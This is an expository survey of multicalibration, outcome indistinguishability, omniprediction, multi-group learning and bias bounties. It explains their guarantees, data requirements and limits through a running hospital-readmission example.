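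No hospital could achieve this from a sample. A patient either returns or does not, and one outcome can't show whether the chance was 0.2 or 0.6. The number of outcomes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. N people form 2^N groups, so the hospital would need a number of outcomes proportional to the whole population. A useful class has to contain far fewer than 2^N groups.

Even the true probabilities depend on the features available. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not reveal who will repay a loan.

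### Predictions that pass for real outcomes

Dwork and colleagues give multicalibration another interpretation, based on statistical tests. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached. Either the outcomes are real, or a computer has drawn them at random from the program's scores, so that a patient with a score of 0.3 survives in 30% of draws. The program satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a class of tests if every test A in the class accepts real and simulated files about equally often:

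|Pr[A(x, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(x, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In the hospital example, a test could accept the files of young urban patients who returned within a month. It would accept 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of the real files, but 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% of files with outcomes simulated from the constant score of 0.4. The gap of 0.05 is the population-weighted error for young urban patients. After the corrections, the test accepts 15% of both the real and the simulated files.

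This correspondence holds in general. Passing tests that use only the features and the outcome is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and passing tests that also use the person's score is equivalent to multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues prove both equivalences, and the class of tests and the matching class of groups are about equally complex.

A model can pass every efficient test and still be far from the truth. Suppose that half of all patients are certain to return and half are certain not to, but no efficient rule can separate them. A score of 0.5 for everyone then passes, although it is wrong by 0.5 for each patient. Dwork and colleagues conclude that observation alone can't recover the true laws behind the data. A multicalibrated score of 0.5 should therefore be read as a rate that holds across every group in the class to which the patient belongs, not as a fact about that patient.

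The board could also ask the program for its predictions about other, invented patients, or read the program's code. Some models pass these tests too, but they may have to be enormous. For tests that query the program, the size of the constructed model grows exponentially in 1/ε². Dwork and colleagues also show that a very large model is sometimes unavoidable, assuming that counting fully connected clusters in a network is as hard as it seems. Queries therefore make an audit much more powerful. On this basis, the researchers argue that auditors of the risk scores used in courts must at least be able to query the program, because a record of its past predictions is not enough.

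### One predictor for many decisions

The right decision to make from a score depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a nurse's visit costs 1 and always prevents a return to hospital. If a return costs c, the hospital should send a nurse to the patients whose chance of returning without a visit is above 1/c.

| Cost of a return | Decision with the true rates | Cost per patient | Decision with 0.4 for everyone | Cost per patient |
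|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Visit young urban and old rural | 0.7 | Visit nobody | 0.8 |
| 4 | Visit young urban and old rural | 0.9 | Visit everyone | 1.0 |
| 10 | Visit everyone | 1.0 | Visit everyone | 1.0 |

A hospital could instead train a yes-or-no rule directly, assuming a return costs 2. The rule would select young urban and old rural patients for visits. If the cost of a return later rose to 10, using that rule would cost 1.5 per patient. With accurate scores, the hospital would only have to change the cutoff.

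A *loss function* ℓ states the cost of each action under each outcome. Let k_ℓ(v) be the best action when the chance of the outcome is v. A predictor p is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss in some family and every rule c in a benchmark class,

E[ℓ(Y, k_ℓ(p(X)))] ≤ E[ℓ(Y, c(X))] + ε.

So one predictor does about as well as the best benchmark rule for each loss, even if the best rule differs between losses. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea and proved that multicalibration over the benchmark class is enough to guarantee this for all convex losses that don't change too sharply with the action. This covers the nurse visits if an action is the probability of a visit.

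The proof works separately on each set of people with the same score v. A benchmark rule may treat some people in the set differently from others, but multicalibration ensures that its actions have almost no correlation with the outcome inside the set, so the rule gains almost nothing by varying them. Because the loss is convex, giving everyone in the set the rule's average action does about as well or better. The best single action for a set in which a fraction v has the outcome is k_ℓ(v), which the predictor already recommends. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) states a precise version for predictions that arrive one at a time, in which the omniprediction error is at most twice the multicalibration error for a suitable class.

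Multicalibration is more than this purpose requires, and *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that it takes a lot of data. An approach based on outcome indistinguishability needs less. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) builds its tests from the loss functions. Each test measures how much more a benchmark rule loses than the predictor's recommended action. When the outcomes are simulated from the predictor's own scores, the recommended action is the best possible, so on average this difference can't be negative. If the average is nearly the same with real outcomes, no benchmark rule can beat the predictor by much. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains that a predictor meets this condition, even for nonconvex losses, if it is multiaccurate and also calibrated for the population as a whole.

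Omniprediction does not guarantee fairness to groups, because an omnipredictor's scores can be wrong on average even for the whole population. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove that an omnipredictor remains one if its scores move towards the true probabilities, even by a different amount for each person. In the hospital example, with rules about a single attribute as the benchmark, the constant score of 0.4 is an omnipredictor. Suppose the scores for young urban and old rural patients rise to their true rate of 0.6, while everyone else's stay at 0.4. The new scores are still an omnipredictor, and decisions based on them are never worse than before, but the average score is now 0.5, while only 40% of patients return. The test-based condition in the previous paragraph is stronger, and Casacuberta and colleagues show that it requires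 a form of calibration and multiaccuracy.

### Biased records and unequal benefits

All of these guarantees compare scores with recorded outcomes. Suppose old rural patients fall ill again at a rate of 0.6, but two thirds of those who fall ill go to a local clinic that the hospital's records leave out. Their recorded rate is then 0.2. If the hospital starts by giving every patient the average recorded rate of 0.3, multicalibration would lower the old rural patients' score to 0.2, further from the true rate. The measured squared error would fall, and the scores would pass every audit based on the records. A richer class of groups can make this problem worse by letting the algorithm reproduce the bias in finer detail. A reward model calibrated to people's recorded choices would inherit their biases in the same way.

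Hébert-Johnson and colleagues name unfair data as the most important problem that multicalibration does not address. They also accept a criticism by Kilbertus and colleagues that any criterion based only on predictions, outcomes and features can miss discrimination, because discrimination can work through causal relationships that such data don't reveal. They respond that multicalibration is meant only to prevent harm that the learning algorithm adds. The lender in the first section, for example, could have had perfect records and still caused harm, because its algorithm failed to look for differences within the poor community.

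Accurate scores do not ensure that groups benefit equally, even when the records are perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add a second city, B, to their weather example. B has a 20% chance of rain each day, and it rains there on two days out of ten. The forecasts for B and for the original city, A, are both calibrated. But on the days that turned out sunny, the forecast had been 80% rain in A and 20% in B, and the mayor of A complains that A's forecasts drove tourists away. The mayor is asking for balance, a requirement that people with the same outcome have the same average score whatever their group. Calibration and balance can't both hold except in trivial cases. The researchers side with the forecaster, who could not have known which days would be sunny.

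That answer is less satisfying when the difference between the groups results from injustice. Suppose a lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, and the members of some group have an accurately estimated chance of 60% because past discrimination has kept their wages low. None of them gets a loan, although most would repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be right in such cases. They suggest making the scores multicalibrated first and then applying a separate correction, such as one that equalises error rates, but they leave the details to later research. Keeping the steps separate lets the lender see what the correction costs.

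They also describe a case where such a correction would do harm. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetics company that lowered their risk scores to equalise error rates would mislead the people most at risk. Multicalibration would instead require the company to predict accurately within the Ashkenazi population, so it could not give everyone in it the same high score.

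Multicalibration does nothing for the creditworthy members of a group when the features are too coarse to identify them. Dwork and colleagues reply that an institution can collect better features and let the algorithm continue from its current scores. Each useful new feature leads to corrections that bring the scores closer to the truth, so the number of such rounds is limited. Better features help when information about people is missing, but not when the recorded outcomes are wrong. The hospital, for example, would need the clinic's records to correct the scores of its old rural patients.

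## Matching the best available model on every group

The hospital's constant score of 0.4 is calibrated on every group defined by one attribute, but other simple models predict returns better for young patients. Multi-group learning rules out this failure by requiring a single predictor to do nearly as well on every group as the best available model for that group.

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, gave the general definition. The developer chooses a group class G and a class H of benchmark models, called hypotheses. A loss function rates each prediction from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), and L(f | g) is the average loss of predictor f among the members of group g. The promise is that for every group g in G,

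L(f | g) ≤ min over h in H of L(h | g) + ε.

Suppose the hospital wants a yes-or-no prediction, and H contains only rules that use at most one attribute. Some of the error rates are:

| Rule | Young | Old | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody returns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Urban patients return | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Rural patients return | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Young urban and old rural patients return | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

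Ordinary learning picks the hypothesis with the lowest overall error, which predicts that nobody returns. Its error is 0.1 higher than the best hypothesis for young patients, and 0.1 higher than the best one for old patients. The combined rule in the last row matches the best hypothesis for both groups. It is not in H because it uses two attributes, but the definition allows predictors outside H.

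The best hypotheses for two overlapping groups may disagree about people in both. A predictor that satisfies both groups still exists if a group's loss is the average of its members' losses, because the best possible prediction for each person is also the best for every group. No group has to do worse for another to do better, unlike under Kearns and colleagues' equal false-positive rates. The guarantee is impossible for some other losses, including the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, for which Rothblum and Yona cite an earlier proof.

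The strength of this guarantee depends on the class of groups and the class of models, H. Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer who wanted to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or fill H with models that work badly for that group.

### A predictor can be calibrated and still fail

The combined rule has the lowest possible error on every group, so it satisfies the guarantee for any H. But if the hospital reads its answers as scores of 1 and 0, they are badly calibrated, because only 60% of the patients with a score of 1 return, while 20% of those with a score of 0 do.

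The constant score of 0.4 fails in the opposite way. If G contains only single-attribute groups, the score is calibrated on all of them. But with a cutoff of 0.5, it predicts that nobody returns, which is wrong for 40% of young patients, while the rule "urban patients return" is wrong for 30%. The constant score also has a higher squared error on young patients than a model that gives rural patients 0.2 and urban patients 0.6, which are the true rates among the young.

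Multicalibration would detect this failure if its class also contained the young urban patients, the part of the group where the better rule makes a different prediction. Rothblum and Yona also show that calibration error can serve as the loss. With this loss, a multicalibrated predictor satisfies the multi-group guarantee for every H.

### Letting each group's model vote on its own members

The hospital could fit a separate model to each set of patients who belong to exactly the same groups. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, prove that this works poorly when there are many groups. The hospital could instead fit one model per group and take a majority vote among the models for a patient's groups. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, construct a case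 with only three groups and two hypotheses where every such vote does more than 0.25 worse on some group than that group's best hypothesis.

A weighted vote does work if the weights depend on past performance. Tosh and Hsu use a technique called *sleeping experts*. Each expert is a pair of a group and a hypothesis. It is awake, and votes, only when the current patient belongs to its group. The algorithm goes through the training data one patient at a time and adjusts the weights after each outcome. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, uses a simple adjustment for the experts that are awake:

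new weight = old weight × (1 + η × (loss of the weighted vote − expert's own loss)).

Here η is a small learning rate, say 0.1. Suppose the expert for young patients predicts that a young urban patient will return, the expert for urban patients predicts the opposite, and each has a weight of 0.5. The patient returns, so the vote's loss is 0.5. The first expert's weight rises to 0.525 and the second's falls to 0.475. The experts for old and rural patients keep their weights, because this patient provides no evidence of how well they predict for their own groups.

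Over the whole run, the vote does almost as well as any expert on the patients for whom that expert was awake. To get a predictor for new patients, the algorithm keeps the weights from every step and picks one step at random for each prediction. Each step's weights came only from earlier patients, so the loss on the next patient was a fair test of them. If the sample contains n_g members of group g, Tosh and Hsu prove that the predictor's excess loss on the group is at most about

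√(log(|G| × |H|) / n_g),

where |G| and |H| are the numbers of groups and hypotheses. Apart from the logarithm of |G|, this is the rate the hospital would get by training on that group alone.

The formula shows how the error shrinks as a group's sample grows, but the theorem's constants are too large for planning how much data to collect. With the 59,049 groups that ten attributes define, 1,000 hypotheses and 95% confidence, a group would need about 15 million members in the sample to guarantee an excess error of at most 0.1. The algorithm also stores a weight for every pair of group and hypothesis, which is impossible for very large classes.

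### Adding a better model whenever someone finds one

Tosh and Hsu's other algorithm produces a decision list, a series of "if" rules that the predictor checks in order. It starts with the hypothesis that has the lowest overall error. It then searches for a group g and a hypothesis h that beats the current predictor on g by more than a set tolerance. If it finds a pair, it puts "if the patient is in g, use h" at the front of the list and searches again.

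In the hospital example, the list starts with the rule "nobody returns", which has an error of 0.4. The search might find young patients and the rule "urban patients return", which lowers the overall error to 0.35. It could then find old patients and the rule "rural patients return", which lowers it to 0.3. The list now makes the same predictions as the combined rule, and no pair of group and rule can improve it.

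Each update reduces the overall error by the group's mass times the improvement on that group. If this product is always at least ε, there can be at most 1/ε updates, since the error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero.

A decision list is easier to read than a weighted vote, and it always gives the same patient the same answer. But its guarantee requires more data, roughly 1/ε³ examples instead of 1/ε², because a list with many rules has more chances to fit noise. The order of the rules also matters, and the hospital can't work it out from group sizes and error rates alone. Tosh and Hsu describe two populations with the same group sizes and the same error rates for every hypothesis on every group, yet no single list works for both.

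### Bias bounties

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, independently arrived at the same list, but they let outsiders search for the groups. Software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. In a bias bounty, a company releases a model and pays people who find a group for which the model performs badly. A participant submits two programs, one that identifies the group and another that predicts better for its members.

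A submission needs both a rule that defines the group and a model that does better on it. A list of misclassified photographs might be cherry-picked, but the company can run a rule on new data. A group such as blurry images may have a high error that nobody can reduce, so the better model is needed to prove that improvement is possible.

The company tests each submission on held-back data and accepts it if the group's share of the data times the measured improvement is at least 3ε/4. With enough data, every accepted submission has a true product of at least ε/2, and every rejected one has a true product below ε. Each accepted submission therefore lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, and since error can't be negative, the company can accept at most 2/ε submissions. If it pays in proportion to the product, it can also bound the total cost in advance.

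After many attempts, participants might tailor their submissions to the held-back data, so the company tells them only whether it accepted each one. Because few are accepted, the number of possible histories of answers stays small enough that the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 9 million cases for a million submissions and about 13 million for a billion. That is a lot of data for a coarse test, since for a group making up a tenth of the population, a product of 0.05 means an improvement of 50 percentage points.

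A new rule at the front of the list could undo an earlier fix. Suppose the company has already accepted a model for young patients, and someone submits one for urban patients that makes fewer mistakes on them overall but more on those who are young. After each acceptance, the algorithm compares the new predictor with all its earlier versions on every group it has accepted. If an earlier version did better on young patients by enough to pass the usual test, the algorithm adds another rule at the front that sends young patients back to that version. The earlier version is still part of the list, so the new rule can simply point to it. Each repair also lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, so repairs count towards the same limit of 2/ε and the process still ends.

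After the repairs, an accepted group's error can exceed its lowest earlier level by at most ε divided by the group's mass, so small groups again have weaker protection. Groups that nobody has submitted have no protection. In an experiment on predicting income in Oregon, the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose noticeably when the researchers added models for young and middle-aged people, before they had added one for that group.

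The order of submissions can also matter. The researchers trained models for 11 demographic groups on New York employment data and submitted them in two different orders. The final overall error differed by 0.0004, but the error for Black residents differed by 0.065.

The researchers also tried the method in a 2022 class at the University of Pennsylvania, with 83 students in 36 teams. The best teams combined their own ideas about groups with automated searches. One of the most successful teams cut the overall error from 0.280 to 0.167 with 15 accepted submissions. Its first two groups, men and women, accounted for 97% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from replacing a weak starting model rather than from discovering neglected groups. Some of the later gains may be noise, because the students could see their exact results on the held-back data and the last group contained only 0.09%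 of cases.

An earlier bounty, Twitter's week-long 2021 contest about its image-cropping algorithm, was less automated and used written submissions and human judges. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a survey of such programmes, describes a concern that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the findings. Automatic updates would help with the second problem, but the company would still choose the data, the loss and the threshold.

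Globus-Harris and colleagues say the main limitation is the data. Like multicalibration, a bounty can't make up for poor samples or missing features, but it can help reveal them. A group whose error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it may need better data.

### The cost of searching groups and models together

Okoroafor shows that the extra data for the decision list is unnecessary. About (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the two classes. Here ε limits the excess loss on each group multiplied by the group's mass. The algorithm is a game like the one that Kearns and colleagues used. In each round:

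1. An auditor uses an ERM oracle to find pairs of a group and a hypothesis that would have beaten the learner on earlier patients. It adds random noise to the past results, so that repeated searches return different pairs.
2. The learner receives a new patient, picks at random one of the auditor's pairs whose group contains that patient, and copies its prediction.

The learner's expected loss equals the average loss of the pairs it might copy, whatever the outcome, so the auditor gains almost nothing. The auditor's choices also do nearly as well over time as the best single pair, so no pair can beat the learner by much. The final predictor averages the learner's behaviour over all rounds, and a further step can make it deterministic if the inputs have a natural order.

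No algorithm can manage with much less data, even with unlimited computation, if the classes meet some mild conditions. When one of the groups is the whole population, the task includes ordinary learning, which already takes about d_H/ε² examples. The groups add their own cost. Suppose H contains a hypothesis and its exact opposite. The predictor must then compete with every classifier that follows the hypothesis inside some group and the opposite outside it. These classifiers are as varied as the groups themselves, so learning to match them takes about d_G/ε² examples. (Multicalibration can need more data than this, which the next section covers.)

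This method needs more computation. The number of oracle calls grows with the square of the number of examples, so 200,000 examples would mean about 40 billion calls. The oracle also has to search over groups and hypotheses jointly, and a search that alternates between the two can get stuck. In the hospital example, suppose the current predictor and the candidate hypothesis both predict that nobody returns, and the candidate group is all patients. Changing only the group doesn't help, because the predictor and the hypothesis make identical predictions. Changing only the hypothesis doesn't help either, because no other single-attribute hypothesis has a lower error across all patients. But changing both at once, to young patients and "urban patients return", would be an improvement.

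Okoroafor proves that the joint search can be NP-hard even when searching each class separately is easy. The proof uses the maximum cut problem, in which the nodes of a network must be split into two sets with as many links as possible between them. The group assigns each node to one of the sets, and the hypothesis has to copy the assignment. The result applies to algorithms that solve the joint search exactly. It is still unknown in general whether some other algorithm could reach the optimal rate with separate oracles.

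One exception is when each person belongs to at most k groups and the algorithm can list those groups. The masses of all the groups then add up to at most k, so at most k/ε groups can have a mass of ε or more. Smaller groups satisfy the mass-weighted guarantee automatically. The algorithm finds the larger groups by listing the memberships of a random sample, trains one hypothesis for each group, and combines the hypotheses with sleeping experts. It needs about (d_H + log k)/ε² examples and an oracle only for H, which it calls at most 2k/ε times.

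This works well for nested groups such as country, region and town. With five levels and ε = 0.01, it takes at most 1,000 calls. If the groups are defined by every combination of twenty yes/no attributes, k is about a million and the limit is 210 million calls. That is far fewer than the 3.5 billion groups, but still impractical.

### Small groups and perfect models

To guarantee an average excess loss of at most ε within every group of mass γ or more, Okoroafor's general algorithm must be run with an overall target of γε, so its data requirement grows as 1/γ². The requirement for sleeping experts grows only as 1/γ, because they adapt to the size of each group. The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors, and the number in its last column multiplies the class term.

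| Method | Examples needed | Multiplier for γ = 5%, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list, finite classes | log(\|G\| × \|H\|)/(γ²ε³) | 400,000 |
| Joint oracle | (d_G + d_H)/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |
| Sleeping experts, finite classes | log(\|G\| × \|H\|)/(γε²) | 2,000 |
| At most k listable groups per person | (d_H + log k)/(γε²) | 2,000 |
| The same, with a perfect hypothesis for every group | (d_H + log k)/(γε) | 200 |

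The last row is lower because perfect hypotheses are easier to recognise. A hypothesis that is wrong 10% of the time will probably make a mistake within a few dozen examples, and one mistake rules it out. Telling a hypothesis with 30% error from one with 40% error takes many more examples, because both make mistakes.

Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, prove a similar rate, about (d_G + d_H)/(γε), without requiring the groups to be listable. Their method looks for any classifier that fits the data perfectly and agrees, on each group, with some hypothesis in H. The set of such classifiers can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally make learning impossible. The method still works because the guarantee bounds the error on each group separately, and within a group the classifier behaves like a single hypothesis.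 But finding such a classifier is NP-hard, even with few groups and an easy H. When there are few enough groups to train a model for each, Ardeshir and colleagues avoid this problem by using a sleeping-experts method to combine those models.

Perfect hypotheses are rare in practice, since two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Sun and colleagues show that a group can get the faster rate without one if some hypothesis makes the best possible yes-or-no prediction for every member and no member's true probability is too close to 0.5. Young patients in the hospital example qualify because "urban patients return" is the best prediction for all of them, and their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 are at least 0.1 away from 0.5. The whole population does not qualify, because no single-attribute rule is best for everyone. The algorithm, a version of sleeping experts, works without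 a list of the qualifying groups, and the other groups keep the slower rate.

Sun and colleagues construct cases where, in every group, one hypothesis beats all the others on average, yet no algorithm can improve on the slower rate. This can happen because a hypothesis that does best on average across a group can still do worse than another among members who also belong to a second group, and the predictor has to satisfy that group too.

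## How much data and computation multicalibration needs

The number of examples needed to match the best available model on every group grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error allowed. For multicalibration it grows as about 1/ε³, where ε limits the sum of the biases across all scores on the worst group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that, up to logarithmic factors, this many examples are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Halving ε therefore multiplies the data requirement by about eight for multicalibration, compared with four for matching the best model.

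A rough calculation shows where the third power comes from. Suppose the hospital rounds every patient's estimated risk to one of K evenly spaced scores. Rounding can bias the scores by up to about 1/K. The hospital also has to estimate how often patients with each score return. If it has n patients, spread evenly over the scores, each estimate uses n/K patients and is off by about √(K/n). To keep both errors near ε, the hospital needs K = 1/ε scores and n = K/ε² = 1/ε³ patients. With ε = 0.01, that means 100 scores with 10,000 patients each, or a million patients. Ordinary calibration needs fewer patients because the hospital can give everyone the same score, the overall return rate, which it can estimate from about 1/ε² patients, or 10,000.

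The number of groups matters much less. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, put the total at about 1/ε³ + (log N)/ε² for N groups. For the 3.5 billion groups that twenty yes/no attributes define, log N is 22, so at ε = 0.01 the groups add 220,000 patients to the million. Small groups need more data. If the hospital wants an error of at most 0.1 inside a group with 5% of the population, it has to set ε to 0.005, which raises the 1/ε³ term to 8 million patients.

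All these figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparing methods. Methods have improved considerably since the original 2018 algorithm, which needs about 1/ε⁷ examples by the same measure.

### Why some groups force a predictor to use many scores

The rough calculation works only if no predictor can get by with fewer scores. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a case where none can. In the hospital example, each patient would have one recorded number, a severity level from 1 to m, where m is a little below 1/ε and all levels are equally common. The return rate rises with severity in steps. The odd levels have known, evenly spaced rates. Each even level has either the same rate as the level below it or a slightly higher one, by an amount γ proportional to 1/m. These choices encode a hidden message of m/2 bits. The possible messages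 come from an error-correcting code, so any two differ in at least an eighth of their bits.

On this staircase, a multicalibrated predictor has to be accurate. Suppose it gives a score of 0.4 both to patients at level 10, who return at a rate of 0.3, and to patients at level 60, who return at a rate of 0.5. The score is right on average, but it is too high for the group of patients at level 30 or below. Because return rates never fall as severity rises, each score has a cutoff that separates the patients for whom it is too high from those for whom it is too low. This cutoff can differ between scores, but multicalibration measures all the scores against one group at a time. The researchers therefore use a set of about log⁴(1/ε) groups whose weighted combinations approximate every cutoff. With these groups in the class, the average distance between the scores and the true rates is at most about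 log m times the multicalibration error.

Anyone can recover the message from an accurate predictor's scores. The staircases for two different messages are at least γ/16 apart on average, so scores within γ/64 of the true rates on average are closer to the true staircase than to any other.

But learning the message takes about m³ patients, or 1/ε³. There are m/2 such levels, and at each one it takes about m² patients to tell whether the rate is higher by about 1/m, just as it takes about 10,000 coin flips to detect a bias of one percentage point. The formal proof uses Fano's inequality, from information theory. The message contains about m bits, and each patient's outcome provides at most about 1/m² of a bit.

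The bound holds even for learners with unlimited computing power, but the proof covers only very small ε. With the constants in the proof, the smallest staircase has 16 levels and corresponds to an error target of about two in a million. The theorem therefore shows how fast the data requirement must grow as ε approaches zero, but it does not give a definite requirement at ε = 0.01.

The 1/ε³ requirement also depends on the number of groups growing, if only slowly, as ε shrinks. With a fixed list of N groups, the hospital can sort patients by which groups they belong to and give each resulting cell its own average. There are at most 2^N cells, so this takes about 2^N/ε² patients, which grows only as 1/ε² because N is fixed. This is less than 1/ε³ only if 2^N is below 1/ε, which at ε = 0.01 means six groups or fewer.

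### The price of not listing the groups

Algorithms that need only 1/ε³ + (log N)/ε² examples keep track of every group, which is impossible for a class such as all small decision trees. Okoroafor studied learners that can access the class only through an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns the best-fitting rule for weighted data. If the class has VC dimension d, the oracle-based algorithm needs about d/ε³ examples, while a learner that can list the class, or a finite set of rules that approximates it, needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε².

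For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the oracle-based algorithm needs 100,000 examples. The listing algorithm needs only 11,000, but its list could have about 10^100 entries.

The extra computation comes from the absolute values in the definition of multicalibration error. An oracle can find the group with the largest total error, but errors with opposite signs cancel in that total. Suppose young patients with a score of 0.2 return more often than predicted, and young patients with a score of 0.6 return less often. To detect both errors at once, the learner has to flip the sign of the errors at one of the two scores before it calls the oracle. The right signs to flip are not known in advance, and with K scores there are 2^K possible patterns, about a thousand for ten scores and about 10^30 for a hundred.

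Okoroafor's algorithm instead uses fewer than 4K fixed patterns. They come from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two columns agree in exactly half of their entries. For any errors at the K scores, at least one of these patterns detects at least 1/√K of their total size. The learner must therefore reduce the errors it can detect to about ε/√K. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so this multiplies the data needed for the class by K, or about 1/ε. Trying all 2^K patterns would avoid the extra factor and might be feasible with ten scores, but not with a hundred.

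The algorithm makes about d/ε⁶ oracle calls, or 100 million in the example, in 100,000 rounds of about 1,000 calls each. The calls within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run one after another.

If d lies between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε, no learner restricted to a polynomial number of oracle calls can do much better. The proof divides patients into about 1/ε blocks, each with about d types of patient, and sets each type's return rate slightly above or below the centre of its block. A few groups in the class would reveal which types are above and which are below, and a learner with a list of the class could test those groups directly. But the class also contains a huge number of random decoy groups. Unless the learner already knows the answer, some decoy fits any query it sends at least as well as the revealing groups do, and the oracle returns that decoy. The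 learner then has to estimate the rates of about d/ε types from the data, which takes about 1/ε² examples per type.

Okoroafor designed these classes to defeat an oracle, and a natural class such as small decision trees may be easier. If the learner can read the class's description, the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm with the lower data requirement. Whether one exists is an open question.

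The stricter swap version of multicalibration, which picks the worst group separately at each score, needs about d/ε³ examples even when the learner can list every group in the class. This is because a group covering only one block adds little to the ordinary error, while the swap error adds up the errors of a different group at each score. The 1/ε³ dependence holds even for simple cutoffs, which have a VC dimension of 1. Okoroafor's oracle-based algorithm for the swap version uses about d/ε⁴ examples and d/ε⁷ oracle calls, or a million examples and a billion calls when d = 100 and ε = 0.1. It is not known whether an oracle-based learner can reach d/ε³ examples.

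### Giving identical patients the same score

The first algorithms to reach 1/ε³ produced *randomized* predictors, which draw each patient's score from a distribution. Like Kearns and colleagues' mixtures of classifiers, they can treat identical patients differently. Noarov and Roth add that this randomness complicates audits, reproducibility and decisions based on the scores.

Making the draws once, at the end of training, and keeping them does not always solve the problem, as a simple example from Noarov and Roth shows. Half of all patients are of type A and never return, and the other half are of type B and always return. A randomized predictor gives type A a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise. For type B, the probabilities are reversed. Of the patients who receive a score of 1/3, one third are of type B, so exactly one third return. Likewise, two thirds of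 the patients who receive a score of 2/3 return, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

If we fix one draw for each type and both types get the same score, half of the patients with that score return, and the error is 1/6. If the types get different scores, the error is at least 1/3. Okoroafor calculates that replacing each type's random score with its average is even worse, since type A gets 4/9 and type B gets 5/9, for an error of 4/9. A deterministic predictor that gives type A a score of 0 and type B a score of 1 is much better, but fixing the draws of the randomized predictor can't produce it.

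Records that many patients share cause the problem. If every record is rare, fixing the draws does little harm, because the errors from many independent draws mostly cancel. If a record is very common, the hospital can estimate its return rate directly. But many records fall in between. At ε = 0.1, Noarov and Roth's estimates imply that fixing the draws is safe for records that each cover less than about 0.1% of the population, and that direct estimation works for those that each cover more than about 10%. Using separate rules for common and rare records would close the gap between these thresholds, but would require about 1/ε⁵ examples.

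Their method uses the sample to compute a confidence interval for each record's return rate. The interval is narrow for common records and covers everything from 0 to 1 for rare ones. The method then trains a randomized predictor that may only use scores in or near the interval, so its scores vary less for more common records. The draws can then be fixed safely. In the example, the intervals for the two types shrink towards 0 and 1, which rules out the misleading scores of 1/3 and 2/3. The method needs no more data than a randomized predictor, apart from logarithmic factors, and Okoroafor uses it to make the oracle-based predictor deterministic too.

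Identical records now always get identical scores, but two patients whose records differ in a trivial detail can still get different scores because of a random draw during training.

### Predictions that arrive one at a time

A weather forecaster must issue each day's forecast before seeing the outcome, and cannot assume that the days are a random sample. In this setting, researchers measure the total error over T forecasts. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this total must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), which matches the best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. For a million forecasts, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.01 per forecast. Reaching an average error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε³ forecasts, the same power of 1/ε as when the data are a random sample.

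Ordinary calibration is easier. Its best possible rate is unknown, but lies between T^0.544 and slightly less than T^(2/3). To see why groups make a difference, suppose the forecaster knows each day's true chance of rain. An honest forecaster who rounds it to one of K scores accumulates a rounding error of about T/K and a noise error of about √(KT). The sum is smallest when K is about T^(1/3), which gives an error of about T^(2/3). A dishonest forecaster can do slightly better. If it has rained on too many of the "30%" days so far, the forecaster can announce 30% on a day when the true chance is 20%, which tends to bring the share of rainy days in that group back toward 30%.

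Three groups of days are enough to remove this advantage: those when the forecast is well above the true chance, those when it is well below, and those when it is about right. In the first two groups, the dishonest forecasts all err in the same direction, so their errors add up. In the third group, nothing offsets the noise.

These groups depend on the forecast. If groups may depend only on what the forecaster knows before making the forecast, the proof needs about log³T of them. A fixed number would not be enough, because the forecaster could sort the days into cells and run a separate calibration algorithm in each.

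### Weaker guarantees that need less data

For some uses of a predictor, a weaker guarantee than multicalibration is enough. *Calibrated multiaccuracy* requires only that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole and that the average score is right in each group. Suppose half of all patients are young and half are old, and the hospital gives half the patients in each group a score of 0.3 and the rest a score of 0.5. The young patients with these scores return at rates of 0.2 and 0.6, while the old patients return at a rate of 0.4 whichever score they have. Overall, 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 return and 50% of those with a score of 0.5, and the average score is right for both age groups. But the scores understate the difference in return rates among young patients and differ among old patients whose rates are the same, and multicalibration would rule out both errors.

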